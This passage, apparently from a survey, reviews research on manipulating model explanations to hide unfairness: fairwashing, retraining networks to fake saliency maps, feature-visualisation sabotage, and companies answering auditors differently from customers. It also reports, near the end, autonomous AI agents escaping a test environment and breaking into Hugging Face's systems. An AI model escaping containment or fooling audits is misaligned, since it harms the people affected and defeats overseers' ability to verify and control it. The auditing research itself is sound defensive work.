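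Their definition depends on what the lender has committed to. He has a set of models and search methods, which together produce a set of possible explanations, and a rule for ranking those explanations. An explanation is cherry-picked if the rule doesn't rank it first. Under a rule that prefers fewer changes, the lender should have mentioned gender.

The rule itself can be the trick. In another of their examples, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Two of the five changed records that would lead to approval are:

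| Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

A rule that counts changed features selects the first record, while one that measures distance after rescaling each feature selects the second. Both rules are common. A lender who looks at the options before announcing the distance rule can hide the role of gender and still appear to have followed his own procedure.

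Hinns and colleagues tested how often an auditor would notice that a provider was manipulating its choice of counterfactuals. They used a random forest trained on census data and ran DiCE with ten random seeds for each person. The provider secretly avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, an auditor with the code and seeds could rerun everything and see that some of the explanations weren't the best available. When the provider claimed to change the fewest features, the auditor could not detect the manipulation in the first ten cases, because there was always an equally good explanation that avoided the sensitive features. Among the first 100 cases, the auditor could detect it in eight.

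Without the seeds, an auditor has little evidence for detecting cherry-picking. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, with sensitive features banned in one run of each pair. In 25 pairs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one. DiCE stops at the first solution it finds, so banning some features can accidentally improve the result. An auditor therefore can't infer cherry-picking from poor-looking explanations.

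An auditor who has only the explanations has almost no hope of detecting manipulation, with one exception. If the lender says he uses a linear model, but his explanations imply that a higher income helps women and hurts men, his account must be false, because no linear model without a combined term for gender and income behaves like that.

Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing as much as possible before anyone sees the explanations: the search method, the ranking rule, the way to break ties, the random seeds and the computing budget. They would like regulators to set these standards for each sector, because lenders who choose their own seeds can try hundreds and disclose ten, and rerunning the disclosed procedure shows only that it could have produced the explanation.

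An auditor who can query the model can test the woman's case more directly by changing only the applicant's gender and checking whether the decision changes. This takes one query per person and doesn't depend on the lender's ranking rule. But if the record also lists the applicant as a wife, the altered record describes a male wife, and the training data may contain no such records.

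## The same weakness in gradient maps and feature visualisations

An auditor who has a neural network's weights can explain a prediction without inventing any records. She can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each input feature changes slightly:

h(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_D)

A gradient map, also called a saliency map, is an image showing how fast the model's score changes as each pixel's value changes. If raising a pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score for "dog" by 0.03, that pixel has a gradient of 3. Several popular methods build on this idea. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from a reference image to the actual one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards through the layers to the pixels. Grad-CAM uses gradients to combine the activations of a late layer into a coarse map.

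The basic gradient also involves out-of-distribution inputs, even though it comes from the real image. It describes what would happen if one pixel changed and all the others stayed the same, and most such changes lead off the data manifold, the region where real data lie.

### Slopes that training leaves open

Suppose x₁ = x₂ in every real record, and compare two models:

f(x) = x₁

g(x) = x₁ + k(x₁ − x₂)

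The bracket is zero for all real data, as job minus salary was in the earlier lender's files, so the two models give the same output on real data for any k. Their gradients are (1, 0) and, for g, (1 + k, −k). With k = −1, g's gradient is (0, 1), which attributes the output entirely to x₂. With k = 9, it is (10, −9), which suggests two strong and opposite effects.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) generalise this example in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. If the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold in a D-dimensional space, training fixes the model's slopes in the d directions along the manifold and leaves the other D − d unconstrained. They prove that for any classifier and any target map, another classifier exists that gives the same outputs on all real data but has a gradient map close to the target. The mean squared error between the two maps is at most d/D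 when both are scaled so that no entry exceeds 0.5.

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If such photographs varied in only 30 directions, the bound would be about 0.01. A bound this small means less when the target is mostly dark, because a blank map is equally close to a target with 4% of its entries at 0.5 and the rest at zero. The proof is more informative than the bound because it shows that the new classifier's map matches the target exactly in every direction perpendicular to the manifold.

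Their loan example shows how a bank could use this. A model scores applicants on gender (1 or −1) and income with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so it discriminates heavily against women. The bank adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and then adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score. No applicant's score changes, but the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, so gender looks negligible.

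Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified, and it depends on an exact relationship. A discrepancy of 0.001 in the tax figure would change the score by 1, more than half of the 1.8-point gap between men and women. If the correlations were looser, the model's owner would have to use a smaller multiplier or accept changes in the model's decisions.

### Projecting the gradient onto the data

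The repair that Anders and colleagues propose is to keep only the part of the gradient that points along the manifold. When x₁ = x₂, the data lie along the direction (1, 1), and projecting a gradient (a, b) onto it gives

((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2)

This is (0.5, 0.5) for f and also for g, where k cancels. In the loan example, projection gives about 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for tax for both the honest and the disguised model, so the discrimination is visible again.

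The projection has the same drawback as conditional Shapley values, because x₂ now receives half the credit in a model that never uses it.

Images also require an estimate of the manifold's directions at each picture. For handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, were too varied for this, so the researchers trained an autoencoder instead, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe the task as computationally demanding and difficult for ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger photographs.

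### Retraining the network

An owner can't write down a disguised image classifier as easily as a disguised loan formula, but she can train one. Anders and colleagues started from an ordinary network g and trained a copy g̃ to minimise

Σ ‖g(xᵢ) − g̃(xᵢ)‖² + γ Σ ‖h_g̃(xᵢ) − h_target‖²

The first sum keeps the outputs the same, the second pulls the maps towards the target, and γ sets the balance between them. The target was a picture of the number 42. The retrained networks' maps showed a recognisable 42 for unseen test images, and their accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single retrained network could produce manipulated maps for the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients. Training networks to manipulate the projected maps directly was much less successful.

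Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already shown that this kind of retraining works on ImageNet. They fine-tuned three well-known networks with an added penalty, one version of which pushed each map towards the edges of the picture regardless of where the object was. By their criterion, this version succeeded for Grad-CAM on 82% to 97% of 10,000 test images, depending on the network. Across all their manipulations, the networks' accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

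Swapping the maps of two objects was harder. Heo and colleagues retrained networks so that, in composite pictures of elephants and fire engines, the LRP explanation for one object would highlight the other. This worked in about 95% of cases for VGG19, about a third for ResNet50, and none for DenseNet121. They also trained a network on census data to predict income. LRP gave race and sex high importance until they fine-tuned the network to hide both, and its accuracy stayed essentially unchanged.

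Heo and colleagues tested whether retraining had changed what the network relies on, which would make the new map correct. They altered pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the output fell. The original and manipulated networks responded almost identically when the order came from the original map. When it came from the manipulated map, the output fell more slowly than with random pixels. Deletion tests have problems with unfamiliar inputs too, but two networks that respond alike to the same deletions probably still use much the same parts of the picture.

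### Altering the image

An attacker who can't modify the network may still be able to change its input. In *SoK*, a systematic review of attacks on explanations, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) treat manipulating the input and manipulating the model as separate threats. Input manipulation threatens a user who trusts the model's owner, such as a doctor who receives a tampered scan, while model manipulation threatens an auditor who has reason not to trust the owner.

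Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to an image that would alter its map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They tested 512 ImageNet photographs and let each pixel value change by at most 8 steps, a change that is hard to notice. In one picture of a lorry, the most important region moved from the lorry to a cloud above it.

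Random noise also disturbed the maps, without any attacker. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. But those 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of such an image, and they note that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. Someone who looks at which object the map highlights would therefore be misled less often than the overlap figure suggests.

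They also point out that the gradient correctly describes the network both before and after the change. The network's slopes differ between two almost identical pictures, so the fault lies in the network, not the calculation.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target they chose. They adjusted the image to minimise the distance between its map and the target, plus a penalty for any change in the network's output. This could give a picture of a dog the map of a cat. They tried this on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, and the predicted class never changed.

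They attribute this to curvature. All the inputs that receive the same output form a surface, and the gradient is at a right angle to it. A short step along the surface hardly turns the gradient where the surface is nearly flat, but can turn it a long way where the surface is sharply curved. For example, a step of 0.01 along a circle of radius 1 turns the gradient by about 0.6 degrees, while the same step along a circle of radius 0.01 turns it by 57 degrees.

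Most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and pass positive values through unchanged. The kink at zero gives the surface sharp edges, where the gradient jumps. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth curve,

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

which looks more like a ReLU as β grows. For such a network they prove that two points p and p₀ on the same surface satisfy

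‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ β · C · (distance from p to p₀ along the surface)

where h is the gradient scaled to length 1. Halving β therefore halves the largest change that the bound allows. The constant C depends on the network's weights, so the theorem explains why smoothing helps without predicting by how much.

In Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments, computing the map with β around 1 recovered the original explanation of a manipulated image. Smoothed maps were also harder to manipulate, even when the attacker knew about the smoothing. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the maps of 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image, gave similar protection but needed a separate run for each copy. Heo and colleagues could fool SmoothGrad convincingly by retraining the network, but only by losing around 10 points of top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best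 guesses). The drawback of Dombrowski and colleagues' method is that the map describes a smoothed copy of the network, while the original still makes the decisions.

### Does adversarial training help?

Adversarial training is the standard defence against images that an attacker has altered to change a network's prediction. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks the network and adds the altered images to the training data with their correct labels. Early results suggested that it might also protect explanations. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) links robustness against such attacks to maps that people find easier to interpret. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a version designed to protect the maps, which made them much more stable on handwritten digits with little effect on accuracy.

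The most detailed comparison is *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers attacked Grad-CAM maps of a small network, ResNet20, on CIFAR-10. One attack tried to turn the map into a square while keeping the prediction the same. The attacker knew the defended network's weights and could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. Seven people judged sample maps to decide how closely a map had to resemble a square for the attack to count as a success.

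| Defence | Accuracy on normal images | Maps turned into a square |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 99.8% |
| Plain adversarial training, three versions | 74.6% to 79.8% | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| X-PGD-AT, which also penalises changed maps | 71.0% | 99.9% |
| X-MART, likewise | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| RAR, likewise | 87.1% | 98.3% |
| X-TRADES, likewise | 88.1% | 0.2% |

Plain adversarial training, which ignores explanations, almost completely stopped the attack. Three of the four versions designed to protect explanations mostly failed, although they took about six times as long to train. Plain adversarial training also held up when the attacker had no particular target and just tried to change the map as much as possible.

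The failures may have occurred because Hahnemann and colleagues trained the explanation-aware versions for this test on attacks that left the prediction unchanged, so the networks never had to resist a change in it. When they trained X-PGD-AT on attacks that altered both the prediction and the map, the success rate of the square attack fell from 99.9% to 1.3%. This suggests that a network with stable predictions tends to have stable maps too, but the researchers say the reasons remain unclear.

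Plain adversarial training protected the explanations but lowered accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points, a loss few banks or hospitals would accept for better explanations. X-TRADES lowered it by less than 4 points, but the version in the table was right only 3% of the time when an attacker also targeted the prediction. All these results come from one explanation method, one small network and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Hahnemann and colleagues expect the results to hold for larger networks but lacked the resources to check.

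They also concern only altered images. Heo and colleagues had manipulated the maps of an adversarially trained ResNet50 by continuing the adversarial training during fine-tuning, and the model's accuracy held steady on both normal and attacked images. Adversarial training can therefore help an honest owner whose users may submit tampered images, but it doesn't assure an auditor that a dishonest owner has left the maps unmanipulated.

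### Pictures made to excite one unit

Gradient maps explain one prediction at a time, while feature visualisation is meant to show what a single unit of the network, such as a neuron, responds to in general. It starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the unit's activation. For a unit that responds to feathers, the final image should be full of feather-like patterns. Researchers use these images to study how networks work inside, and some have proposed using them in audits.

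Nothing in this procedure keeps the picture close to real photographs, and a model's owner can exploit that. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a small circuit that gives a unit two kinds of behaviour. It combines a feather unit F, a doughnut unit D and a detector E, which outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for synthetic ones:

B = max(0, D − k·E)

C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E))

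A = B + C

With a large k, such as 1,000, a photograph makes E equal to 1, which forces B to zero, so A equals F. During visualisation E is 0, which forces C to zero, so A equals D. The new unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. Like the scaffolded classifier that hid its use of race from LIME, the circuit depends on a detector that recognises the explainer's inputs. Detection is easy here because the pictures look artificial from the initial noise to the final image, and the detector was right 99.49% of the time.

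Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. They could then shuffle the visualisations among the units or replace them with arbitrary pictures, including the Mona Lisa. The network's top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which its highest-ranked label is correct, fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%.

A second method, which needs no detector, exploits the fact that visualisation drives units to much higher activations than photographs do. The researchers added units that stay inactive below the highest activation they had observed on natural images. In one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 visualisations became nearly identical, and accuracy did not change.

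Geirhos and colleagues doubt that such sabotage will be common and offer it mainly as a proof of concept. It led them to the more important question of whether ordinary networks also process synthetic pictures differently from photographs. They measured how similar the activations were in each layer of an unaltered Inception-V1 for three kinds of pairs: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph paired with the visualisation for its class. They rescaled the results so that same-class photographs scored 1 and different-class photographs scored 0.

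The visualisations scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, the activations for a cat visualisation were about as different from those for a cat photograph as the activations for a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images.

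That conclusion is stronger than the test alone can support. The early layers respond to colours and textures, so a synthetic picture could reasonably differ from a photograph there and still show the right object parts. The low scores in the middle layers are harder to explain this way, because other researchers describe those layers as responding to object parts. But the test covers only one network, one visualisation method and units in the last layer, which the researchers chose because the class each unit should detect is known.

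### What a maximum can tell

A feature visualisation shows an input that activates a unit most, and perhaps also one that activates it least. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well this information predicts the unit's activation on any other input. They assumed that the visualisation finds the exact maximum and minimum, which favours the method because real programs only approximate them.

A model with two inputs between 0 and 1 is enough to show the difficulty:

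f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both f and g reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so they have identical visualisations. But at (1, 0), f returns 0.9 and g returns 0.1. Someone who has only the visualisations can't tell whether the output there is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The simplest prediction rule always guesses the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation, so it is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove in their general theorem that no rule can guarantee a smaller error if all one knows is that the function is a neural network, is piecewise linear, or never decreases as its inputs increase. For every such function, there is another of the same kind with the same maximum and minimum for which the rule's worst-case error is at least half the range.

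The activation can be predicted exactly only if the function is constant or is a straight line in a single input. Knowing that the activation changes slowly everywhere makes it possible to at least tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

These worst-case results cover every possible input, including pictures that no camera would produce, and the function that defeats a given rule may look nothing like a network that anyone would train. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for unknown networks, but does not show how often visualisations mislead people in practice. Geirhos and colleagues still consider visualisations useful for suggesting ideas about a unit, which researchers should then check by other means, such as looking at the photographs that activate the unit most. Other researchers have shown that a dishonest owner can manipulate those photographs too.

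## What auditors and readers can check

People who receive an explanation seldom see the model behind it. Unless they can compare the explanation with the model's decisions, they have to judge it by its content.

### Readers judge by the features they see

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested whether an accurate explanation could persuade people with legal training to approve a biased classifier for bail decisions. They recruited 47 law students, who all reported at least some familiarity with how US courts decide on bail, including 16 who reported in-depth knowledge.

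The students first looked at 37 features from the records of about 32,000 defendants and marked which ones a bail model should and should not use. They unanimously ruled out race and gender. They most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students most wanted. It correctly predicted whether a defendant would flee or reoffend in 83.28% of test cases.

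In this test, 41 students each saw one set of rules and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The classifier was itself a set of readable if-then rules, so the researchers could show it to some of the students and measure how far they trusted it. The others saw one of three explanations, each a different set of rules that imitated the classifier.

| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
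|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that people were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier after seeing the last explanation than after seeing its actual rules. With about ten people per group, the 9.1% who trusted it after seeing the actual rules were probably one person in eleven, and one more would have halved the ratio. Still, almost nobody in one group trusted the classifier and almost everybody in the other did, a difference too large to put down to chance. Participants also explained their answers mainly by whether race and gender appeared in the rules, even though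 the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

All three explanations had high fidelity, meaning they gave the same answer as the classifier for nearly every defendant. But fidelity doesn't measure whether an explanation uses the same features as the classifier. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two features that are always equal, as in the earlier rules "use feature 1" and "use feature 2". If the classifier uses only the prohibited feature and the explanation uses only the permitted one, the explanation has perfect fidelity but never mentions the prohibited feature.

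Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, but several together can come close to revealing race or gender. A second theorem states when this is enough to mislead a reader:

L + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

L is the share of cases that the best unrestricted explanation gets wrong, and ε₊ is the largest share of errors the reader will accept. ε_R is the share of the classifier's decisions that the best model without the prohibited features fails to reproduce. ε_A is the fidelity lost when an explanation of that substitute model must also avoid those features and include the wanted ones. If L is 0.01, ε_R is 0.005 and ε_A is 0.002, the left side of the inequality is 0.022. A reader who requires 97% fidelity allows an error of up to 0.03, and so would accept an explanation that hides the prohibited features.

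More realistic sampling can't prevent this, because the researchers measured fidelity on real defendants and needed no invented records. Letting people ask questions may help. The six remaining students used a tool that could show, for example, how the classifier treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the classifier. Six people are too few to establish much, and the tool's answers have to be accurate.

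### Where an explanation disagrees with the model

The most persuasive explanation was wrong for 1.8% of the test set, about 144 of roughly 8,000 defendants. An auditor can learn something by checking who those defendants are.

*Fairwashing* (2019) identified the risk that a company might explain an unfair model with a fairer-looking one, and showed that an algorithm could find such explanations with high fidelity to the original model. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that these explanations also fitted decisions about people outside the group for which the company had prepared them, and that some worked for other models. They concluded that fairwashing would be difficult to detect in practice.

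Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, proved an impossibility result that is narrower than it may sound. They consider a yes/no decision, two groups of people, and an explanation in the form of a simple model that imitates the original. They measure unfairness by demographic parity, the gap between the two groups' approval rates. Write Δ_B for the original model's gap and Δ_I for the explanation's gap. T is the share of the model's approvals that the explanation also approves, and F is the share of its refusals that the explanation wrongly approves. If T and F are the same in both groups, then

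Δ_B − Δ_I = Δ_B · (1 + F − T)

Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and an explanation that nobody has manipulated reproduces 95% of approvals and 95% of refusals in each group. The explanation predicts approval for 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 40% = 59% of men and, by the same calculation, 41% of women, so it shows a gap of 18 points instead of 20. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing while the original model is unfair. Their theorem doesn't rule out detecting deliberate fairwashing, and an explanation with perfect fidelity would show the full 20-point gap.

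A deliberately misleading explanation produces a different pattern of errors. To show no gap, it might predict approval for 50% of each group. It would then have to predict refusal for 10 of every 60 men whom the lender approved, and approval for 10 of every 60 women whom the lender refused. Its fidelity would still be 90% for both groups, but all its errors would be refusals for men and approvals for women.

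Shamsabadi and colleagues built FRAUD-Detect to look for this pattern. It calculates the explanation's rates of correct and incorrect approvals and refusals for each group, then compares the groups using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It needs only the users' records, the decisions they received and the explanation's predictions. In one test on COMPAS, halving the gap shown by a decision tree quadrupled the divergence.

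The detector's usefulness depends on its threshold. For one COMPAS model with a gap of 0.214, a company that knew about the detector could present an explanation with no gap and stay below a threshold of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 0.107, so it could still hide half the unfairness. Unmanipulated explanations also differ somewhat between groups, which limits how low an auditor can set the threshold.

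An auditor who has the decisions and each person's group can also calculate the lender's 20-point gap without using the explanation. FRAUD-Detect is therefore most useful as evidence that the company manipulated the explanation. It would not detect the perfect-fidelity explanation in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, because that explanation makes no errors to compare.

### Checking one person's explanation against other people's decisions

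Most applicants receive a local explanation, which concerns only their own case. An applicant can't test hers alone, but a consumer group could collect decisions and explanations from many applicants and look for contradictions. KNN-CAD used a similar comparison to find suspicious answers from a model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many people such a check requires.

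An auditor can treat a local explanation as a region around a person's record and a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions inside it. For example, the explanation might be that a lender approves applicants with similar records if they earn more than €30,000. To test this, the auditor finds other applicants in the region and counts how often the rule's decision differs from the model's. An explanation fails if this error rate reaches a chosen limit γ, and the auditor wants to estimate what share of all explanations fail.

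The check works only if the regions contain enough people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define an explanation's local mass as the share of the population inside its region. The locality of the explanation method, λ, is the smallest local mass it produces for anyone. Apart from logarithmic factors, an auditor can succeed with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

people, where ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the limit γ and ε₂ is the permitted error in the estimated share of failures. They also prove a lower bound. For any auditing procedure, there is a model and an explanation method for which the procedure fails at least a third of the time if it has no more than

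c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

people. Here ε is the larger of the two tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When the tolerances are small, both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ. If every region contains 1% of the population, a sample of 10,000 applicants puts about 100 people in even the smallest region. If a region contains one person in a billion, the same sample will almost certainly contain nobody else from it.

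Regions can become this small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other answer on the inner and outer ones. A linear rule can follow a curved surface only over a short distance. As a result, for a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation with d features either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 7 features, the number in COMPAS, an explanation with a lower error rate than that covers at most one person in 729. With 21 features, it covers at most one in about 3.5 billion, so an auditor would expect to sample billions of people before finding another person in the region.

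The spheres are an artificial case, and the lower bound concerns the worst model and explanation method for a given auditor. Real features are often correlated, so real data may vary in fewer directions than it has columns. The results also don't cover SHAP, because a list of Shapley values doesn't specify a region or a rule for deciding other people's cases. But SHAP is no easier to check from letters to applicants, because a company could invent attributions that add up to the correct total, and other applicants' decisions would not directly contradict them.

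Explanations that cover many people can still be tested. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg mention Anchors as useful and auditable for tables with few columns. This method searches for simple conditions under which a model's decision stays mostly the same. A regulator could therefore ask a lender to state how many applicants each explanation covers, and then check the explanation on those applicants. An explanation that passes could still name the wrong features, because a rule can reproduce a model's decisions using features that are correlated with the ones the model uses.

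Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't guarantee that explanations are trustworthy in complex, high-dimensional settings, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. In their framework, the auditor receives decisions and explanations only for a random sample, so even being able to choose queries would be more access than the framework allows.

### When the company answers the auditor differently

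An auditor who sends her own queries can calculate her own explanations, but they describe only the answers she receives. A company that knows it is under audit could give her different answers than it gives customers.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what the regulators would find. The case involved search results rather than explanations, but Meta reportedly adapted what regulators saw to how they looked for it.

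Recent work on such behaviour mostly concerns fairness audits, which compare approval rates between groups. It also matters for explanations, because an auditor needs to know that the answers are genuine before explaining them.

Knowing some of the correct answers independently of the company can help an auditor. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) give the auditor records with known labels. She sends the records to the company, counts how often its answers differ from the labels, and becomes suspicious if the error rate is higher than she would expect from a good model. The company must not know these labels. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if it knows which answers the auditor would consider plausible, it can always choose answers that look both plausible and fair.

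Keeping the labels private isn't always enough. In tests with employment records and photographs of celebrities, companies could typically hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 records, the gap that a company could hide shrank towards zero for the task of recognising whether a person was smiling. In the other three cases, a company could still hide some of the gap. Altered answers stand out in the smile task because good models make few mistakes on it, but on harder tasks they can pass for ordinary errors.

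The labels can also limit the method. If they show no gap between the groups, altering unfair answers to look fair brings those answers closer to what the auditor expects, and in the researchers' model she cannot detect the change. Lending is even harder to audit because nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

A second source of answers can sometimes replace known labels. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) uses a test for inconsistencies between sources. On census data, the test detected 80% of manipulations that changed answers at random within the protected group, but only 57% of those that shifted scores.

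### Hiding which answers the auditor will use

Godinot and colleagues instead prevent the company from knowing which records count. Their protocol, R²esPIR, has four steps:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate records.
2. The company runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically, so it can't change them later.
3. The auditor randomly selects a smaller audit set and retrieves only those answers. Private information retrieval, a form of encrypted lookup, prevents the company from learning which ones she took.
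4. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups and checks a few answers that she already knows from elsewhere.

Suppose an ordinary audit uses 400 records, half from each group, and the company's gap is one percentage point above the limit. Changing two answers (0.01 × 200) can be enough to pass. If the auditor already knows five of the answers, and each has an 80% chance of going unrecognised by the company, the auditor detects the change only about 2% of the time.

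Now suppose the company must answer 2,000 candidate records, again half from each group, without knowing which 400 the auditor will take. Godinot and colleagues calculate how many changes would let it pass with probability 1 − δ:

{ gap above the limit + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min) } · N_min

Here n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit set, and N_min is its size in the candidate set. For a 95% chance of passing, this gives (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or about 220 changes. The company has then altered 11% of its answers instead of 0.5%, and an auditor with the same five known answers detects this about 37% of the time.

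That comparison probably overstates the improvement, because the formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, and a company might pass with fewer, particularly if it accepted a higher risk of failing. Still, under the protocol a company can't be certain of passing, as it can when it knows exactly which records count.

In calculations for three real data sets, R²esPIR often roughly doubled the probability of detection. The probability remained very low, even with 50 known answers, for a hate-speech data set in which the smaller group made up only 8% of the records. The encrypted lookup takes between about a millisecond and four seconds, depending on the size of the database.

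R²esPIR hides which records the auditor retrieves, but a scaffolded classifier detects altered records from their values. R²esPIR alone would therefore not stop such a classifier from making LIME or SHAP explanations misleading. An auditor would also need to use real records, or altered ones that the company can't tell from real ones.

### What a company can change after the audit

A company might answer truthfully and then change its model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness it could add while still giving the same answers for every record that the auditor checked. If the auditor checks B records, the gap between the groups can grow by at least

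max{ (N − B) / s_max, 0 }

N is the number of records on which a changed decision would widen the gap, and s_max is the size of the larger group. For example, an audited model might approve half the people in each of two groups of 1,000. Refusing the 500 approved people in one group and approving the 500 refused people in the other would create the largest possible gap, so N is 1,000. After an audit of 200 records, a gap of (N − 200) / s_max = (1,000 − 200) / 1,000, or 80 percentage points, is still possible. After an audit of 600, a gap of 40 percentage points is still possible.

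These figures apply to a company that can change any decision outside the audited set independently of the others. Verma and colleagues found smaller increases with logistic regression and neural networks, because it is harder to change some of these models' decisions while preserving others. Larger audits reduced the increase, and choosing records close to the boundary between approval and refusal worked better than choosing them at random.

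The bound applies to a single audit whose records the company knows. An auditor can reduce the problem by continuing to collect decisions after the model is deployed, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend research on these continuous audits. Cryptographic proofs can also show that a deployed model meets stated conditions without revealing the model. Godinot and colleagues point out that these proofs usually need the company's active cooperation and may require much more computation.

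### Access to more than the answers

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much an auditor gains from seeing inside the model. They trained 1,500 small neural networks, each with five input features. For each query, a simulated developer returned either the network's real response or its response to a different input. The auditor trained another network to distinguish the two kinds of response.

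When the auditor could see only the final yes or no, her detector did no better than guessing, with a ROC-AUC of about 0.50 however many queries she made. Seeing the network's raw score raised the ROC-AUC by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer closest to the input by another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but using a larger detector rarely did.

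The result for yes/no answers doesn't contradict Garcia Bourrée and colleagues. Goyal and colleagues trained every network on its own randomly generated data, so their auditor had no independent knowledge of the right answer. An auditor with private labels can check the answers against them. The average gains add up to a ROC-AUC of only about 0.69, so access to the hidden layers improved detection but didn't make it reliable. Larger models might give different results.

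How much extra access helped depended on the task. When the auditor only wanted to estimate the gap between two groups from honest answers, more queries and computing power helped more than access to the hidden layers. A regulator should therefore decide what it wants to verify before negotiating access.

Auditors may receive little access even after serious incidents. Goyal and colleagues describe the investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

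Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that post-hoc methods can't certify that a model treats groups by the same criteria, because observational data can't establish this without causal assumptions. This is a strong argument against using an explanation to certify a model, but a weaker one against using it as a lead, since an auditor can follow up a large attribution for race by other means.

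### Models that people can read

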